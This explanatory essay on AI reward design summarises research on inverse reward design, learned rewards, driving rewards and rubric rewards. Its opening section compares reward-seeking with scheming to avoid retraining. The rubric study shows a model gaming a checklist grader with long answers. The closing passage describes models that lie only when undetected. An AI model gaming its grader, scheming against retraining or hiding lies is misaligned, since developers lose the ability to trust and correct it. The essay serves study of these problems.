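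Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, point out that these findings concern awareness of graders and do not measure reward-seeking directly. A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, and it can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

### Observations that would separate the motives

A reward-seeker, a system with learned habits and a system with the intended goal can all behave identically in training. They should respond differently to certain changes:

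| Change | Learned habit | Intended goal | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin moves away from the right-hand end | Runs right | Goes to the coin | Goes wherever it expects the grader to give reward |
| Grader and developer want opposite things | Carries on as before | Follows the developer | Follows the grader |
| Developers offer reward for useless or harmful behaviour | Carries on as before | Probably declines | Accepts |
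| The system is sure that nobody will grade it | Carries on as before | Still does the task | Has no clear reason to do the task |

The last test is difficult to run, because a reward-seeker may always allow for the chance that it is still in training. Any of the tests can also mislead if the system doesn't believe what researchers tell it. Trained systems are also likely to combine reward-seeking with habit. In the corridor example, a robot with u = 3 and v = 2 had both tendencies, and after the change it was only somewhat more likely to follow the habit.

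The grader gap corresponds to the second row. A large gap is evidence against a fixed habit and against simple loyalty to the developer, but it doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, which is close to what Turner meant by a reward optimiser, or it might be a schemer that wants approval in order to avoid retraining. Honest tests could help distinguish the two, because a reward-seeker should accept an offer of reward for bad behaviour, while a schemer should refuse it, as a well-intentioned system would. A model that has a large grader gap and still refuses such offers would therefore deserve particular suspicion.

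## How can designers state what a system is meant to do?

A designer can state a goal by writing a reward, by choosing between examples of behaviour, by listing the outcomes that matter, or by describing it in prose. Each method leaves something out. A written reward covers only the situations the designer thought of, and choices between examples cover only the behaviour people saw. A list of outcomes still needs weights, and prose needs a grader to turn it into numbers. Designers usually discover these gaps only when they compare the system's behaviour with something not used in training.

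### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She writes a reward that works well in tests on dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and drives straight across it. They compare interpreting a reward in context to ordinary conversation, where if someone tells you that some of the apples are red, you infer that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

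Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells crossed. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w a candidate for the weights she really wants, and φ̃ the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. If w is right, that behaviour is worth w·φ̃ to her, so the probability that she would write w̃ is proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where β measures how reliable she is as a designer. Bayes' rule then gives

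P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before we see the designer's reward, and Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that penalises grass and one that doesn't. In her test garden, the first sends the robot round on the dirt and the second sends it across the grass. If she minds about the grass, the dirt route is worth 2 to her and the grass route 0. If she doesn't, the grass route is worth 1 because it is shorter, and the dirt route 0. With β = 1, she would write the penalty with probability 0.88 if she minds and 0.27 if she doesn't. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, seeing the penalty raises the probability that she minds to 0.77. With β = 5, it rises to 0.99.

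Alice's reward gives no such information about lava. No route in the garden crosses lava, so w·φ̃ and Z(w) are the same whether lava is harmless or disastrous. If those two possibilities were equally likely before we saw her reward, they are still equally likely afterward, even if she explicitly gave lava a weight of 0.

A robot can be uncertain about its reward and still take risks. Suppose a direct route across lava is worth 10 if the lava is harmless and −90 if it isn't, a detour is worth 8, and there is a 1% chance that the lava is harmful. The direct route is worth 9 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is the same as planning with the average of the candidate rewards, which ignores the uncertainty. Their robot instead draws a sample of plausible rewards and chooses the route with the best worst case. The direct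 route could score −90, so it takes the detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" compared a cautious robot with one that took the reward literally, using small maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided lava better, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was quite likely to label some of the lava as a target.

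A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even something good, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as an example. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. For example, if the robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there may be no weighted sum of the three that penalises lava correctly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) places fewer restrictions on the form of the true reward, requiring only that Bayesian inference over the candidates be feasible.

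The robot may make better use of its uncertainty by asking questions. It can look for routes that plausible rewards score very differently and ask Alice which she prefers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential. Alice would also learn from the questions what her reward left unspecified, although only for distinctions that the candidate rewards can express.

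### Learning the reward from choices

Designers can fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of answers or clips of behaviour, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, instead of writing one themselves. These choices then serve as the statement of the goal. But many rewards may explain the choices equally well, no matter how many choices people make. A reward is identifiable if enough data would single it out.

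Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Comparisons of complete runs from the same starting state can't reveal potential-based bonuses, but these bonuses don't change the ranking of policies. Comparisons of answers to the same prompt can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every score for that prompt. The constant doesn't affect which answer is best, but it can differ between prompts, so an answer that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another.

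Other ambiguities change what the system learns. Suppose people compare only two-move clips of the corridor robot. A reward of −1 per move and a reward of 1 per move explain their choices equally well, because each reward gives all the clips the same total. But the first makes the robot reach cell 3 as quickly as possible, while the second makes it stay away as long as possible. Comparing complete runs of different lengths would distinguish the two rewards.

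The scale of a reward can also be wrong. If people always choose the option with the higher return, doubling every reward explains their choices just as well. If their choices vary, the Bradley-Terry model sets the scale by how consistent they are. When the true rewards of two answers differ by 2, people should choose the better one 88% of the time. If they choose at random a fifth of the time, that falls to 80% and the fitted gap shrinks to 1.4. With a KL penalty in training, the smaller gap would keep the trained model closer to its starting point.

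A more serious problem is that the data may contain very little of the behaviour that training produces. Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a learned reward can have a low average error and still lead to a policy with high regret, one whose return falls far short of the best achievable. Suppose 99.9% of the answers in the data are good, with a true reward of 1, and 0.1% are of some strange kind, with a true reward of 0. The learned reward correctly gives the good answers 1 but gives the strange ones 2. Its average error is only 0.002, yet a policy that maximises it gives only strange answers.

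Fluri and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. In the example, an error below 0.001 would be enough. For a strange answer to score higher than a good one, the learned reward has to be off by at least 1 on the gap between them, which adds at least 0.001 to the average error. But if strange answers made up one in a trillion of the data, the error would have to be below one in a trillion. The researchers show that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

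Penalising distance from a reference policy reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the reference policy gives strange answers 0.1% of the time and the penalty weight β is 1, the best penalised policy gives them only 0.3% of the time. But if the learned reward had assigned strange answers 10 instead of 2, the best penalised policy would give them 89% of the time, even though the learned reward's average error would be just 0.01.

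A designer is more likely to notice such errors by comparing the learned scores with people's judgements of the trained policy's answers. The designer can also use those judgements in the next round of training.

### How experts write rewards

A designer can instead start from the outcomes that matter and work out a reward from them. Textbooks give similar advice, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, summarise as specifying how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. They reviewed 19 publications that trained driving systems with rewards, and judged that 13 rewarded ways of driving as well as results, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, and steering straight at all times. Such hints can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

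Designers can test a reward by comparing the returns of two runs that everyone would rank the same way. For example, everyone would rank a car that stays parked above one that drives successfully until it crashes halfway. If a reward gives 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that covers four stretches and then crashes has a return of 3, while the parked car has 0. Of the nine published rewards for which this comparison was possible, seven gave the crashing car the higher return.

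They also calculated how much risk each reward accepts. In Knox's example of the car, with returns of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when the probability of success p satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required driving as safely as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest accepted crashes about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for such drivers. One of the nine was for a racing game, so they don't hold it to real-world standards.

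With the same trips, allowing only one crash per million kilometres would require a crash penalty of about 1,000,000. An algorithm that clips rewards, as the Atari player does, would turn this penalty into −1 and the reward for success into 1. The car would then accept one crash for every successful trip.

One objection is that a car facing such a penalty early in training would learn never to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start small and grow to its true size as the car improves. The true reward, which defines the task, stays fixed.

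In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, design rewards for a small grid game. The agent's goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but almost everyone added hints about how to reach the goal.

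When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards had the right best policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because being hungry but not thirsty gives a reward of 0.3 per step. Each number seems a sensible rating of its state, but the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. The participant had rated states one at a time, as 83% of the group did, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

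This finding partly supports inverse reward design, because many rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones, which is the kind of mistake the method expects. However, the mistake is also systematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model of designers' errors and left systematic errors to future work.

Participants also fitted their rewards to whichever algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted. One abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with a descendant of the Atari algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, lowering the learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking that had almost no correlation (0.07) with the original.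 These results come from one small game, but trial-and-error design is common. Of 24 practitioners surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward that way.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the task and one to help the algorithm learn. Knox suggests plotting the return from each during training. If the return from the learning reward rises while the return from the task reward falls, the designer can see that the learning reward is making the system worse at the task. With only the learning reward, the same run would look like a success.

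A separate evaluation metric can also have gaps. California requires companies to report how many miles their self-driving cars travel per disengagement, which is when the system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that a cautious safety driver lowers this figure while preventing collisions, so the figure is more informative alongside miles per collision.

### From objectives to weights

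*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) sets out a procedure meant to let non-experts write rewards. The designer first lists objectives and asks why each one matters. Someone who wants to avoid traffic and roadworks probably wants a shorter trip, and someone who wants to avoid tolls probably wants a cheaper one. The designer then chooses a measure for each of these more fundamental objectives, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its cost in dollars. This should help designers avoid rewarding a means as if it were an end.

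Some objectives are hard to measure. Shi and Knox give the example of measuring collisions by peak acceleration or jerk (how suddenly acceleration changes). But braking hard to avoid a child produces a high reading, while hitting a pedestrian slowly may produce a low one. They suggest using several measures if one can be gamed, so that gaming all of them at once would require something close to the intended behaviour.

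The next step removes redundant measures. The designer draws a graph of which variables cause which, and may leave out a variable if all its direct causes are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set that covers everything. For example, route length and average speed determine a trip's duration, so the reward could include those two instead of duration. This saves measurements, but Shi and Knox use a weighted sum as the reward, and no weighted sum of length and speed can reproduce duration, which is length divided by speed. Adding that ratio as a third term would put duration back in the reward.

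Shi and Knox also suggest that when a designer can't observe an outcome in training, the reward can use the outcome's causes instead. A designer might then reward distance from other cars instead of avoiding collisions. Rewarding distance is one of the hints that Knox and colleagues had criticised.

The last step is to find the weights by asking "would you rather" questions about invented trips. Suppose only time and money matter, and a minute is worth between $0 and $2 to a passenger. If the passenger would pay $10 to arrive ten minutes sooner, a minute is worth at least $1, and the next question can test $1.50. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to a fifth of a cent. With more variables, each answer cuts a region of possible weights in the same way, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of variables. The answers fix only the ratios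 between weights, which is enough to determine the best policies.

Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other, but this also means the procedure can't detect mistakes. If a minute is really worth $0.30 but the passenger misreads the first question and says yes, they will say no to every later question and the estimate will settle at $1. Repeating a few questions would take little time and might reveal the error. The paper reports no experiments, so it is not yet known whether non-experts would write better rewards this way.

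A reward function ignores any outcome that nobody listed, however accurate its weights are. To look for missing outcomes, a designer could show people pairs of runs with equal returns and ask whether they prefer one. For example, if two rides have equal returns but people prefer the one that doesn't make the passenger sick, the reward leaves out an outcome they care about.

Goals that concern how a result comes about need particular care. The forum post *Reward Function Design* distinguishes humans remaining in control from humans ending up in control. A plan that took control away from humans and later returned it would satisfy the second goal but not the first. A reward based only on the final state would not capture this difference, but a designer can measure who is in control throughout a run.

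### Turning prose into a score

Designers can use prose to state goals that are hard to put into a formula. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, including what to do when instructions conflict. To train a model on such a document, developers can have a grader, usually another language model, judge answers against it. They might also break the goal into a rubric, a weighted checklist of criteria, and reward each answer by the weighted share of criteria it meets. What the model is trained to do then depends on the text, the grader and the rule for combining the grader's verdicts.

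*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the last of these by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to answer medical questions with rubric rewards. The model's coverage score, which measured how well its answers met detailed rubrics like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This score measured whether the answers met criteria that doctors had written and training had not used, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

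The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Two language models that compared answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's answer, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

The researchers' explanation is that some criteria are much cheaper to meet than others. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes medical reasoning, while a reminder to drink water takes almost none. If both carry the same weight, a model can make up for a wrong decision with easy advice. To check this before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed:

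| Edit | Weighted sum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer changed these scores by about 1 point. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice therefore changed the score no more than rewording did, and naming one item raised the score by more than the deletion lowered it.

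Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. An answer receives a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's reward if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

Suppose a group contains two criteria of equal weight, an emergency referral that the model gives 20% of the time and advice about fluids that it gives 50% of the time. Under a weighted sum, raising either rate by 50 percentage points adds the same amount to the average reward. If the group gives reward only when both are present, and they occur independently, raising the referral rate by 50 points adds two and a half times as much as raising the fluids rate, because advice about fluids earns nothing without the referral, which the model gives less often.

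With this change, appropriateness after training was 36.8 instead of 26.0, and coverage rose to 35.0. Other versions help to show why:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, much shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
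| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that the weighted sum caused part of the loss. But asking the grader for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric in medicine, and every version still performed well below the untrained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to the group scores still being added together, so that extra material still raises the total.

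Earlier work by Mahmoud and others attributed a similar reversal to rubrics that leave out important failures. Such omissions may also explain some of the remaining gap, since no criterion penalised obscuring a decision with unrequested advice. Fine-tuning on example answers released with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, although accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Good examples may teach a model things that a checklist omits, such as when to end an answer.

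The result also depends on the subject. Training on weighted sums lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers can't fully explain. Language models did all the scoring, so the study doesn't show how doctors or patients would judge the answers.

Designers can use both of the study's checks on their own rubrics. Editing answers and grading them again shows what a rubric rewards without training a model, and keeping some criteria out of training can reveal problems that the main score doesn't show. Neither check helps with behaviour that the grader can't observe.

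*Reward Function Design* gives the example of a penalty for lying, which is the same as a penalty for getting caught if the grader sees only what a system does. A model that never lies and a model that lies only when the grader can't tell both avoid the penalty, and the second also keeps any reward its lies earn. The post argues that such rewards will eventually produce systems that pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to misbehave. That conclusion is stronger than the example supports, because undetected lies may not always earn extra reward, and when the two models earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which one training will produce.

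The post instead proposes a reward that depends partly on what is happening inside the system, which is how it describes human social instincts, but it doesn't offer a finished design. Meanwhile, a designer could check a sample of the model's statements against records that are unavailable to the training grader.
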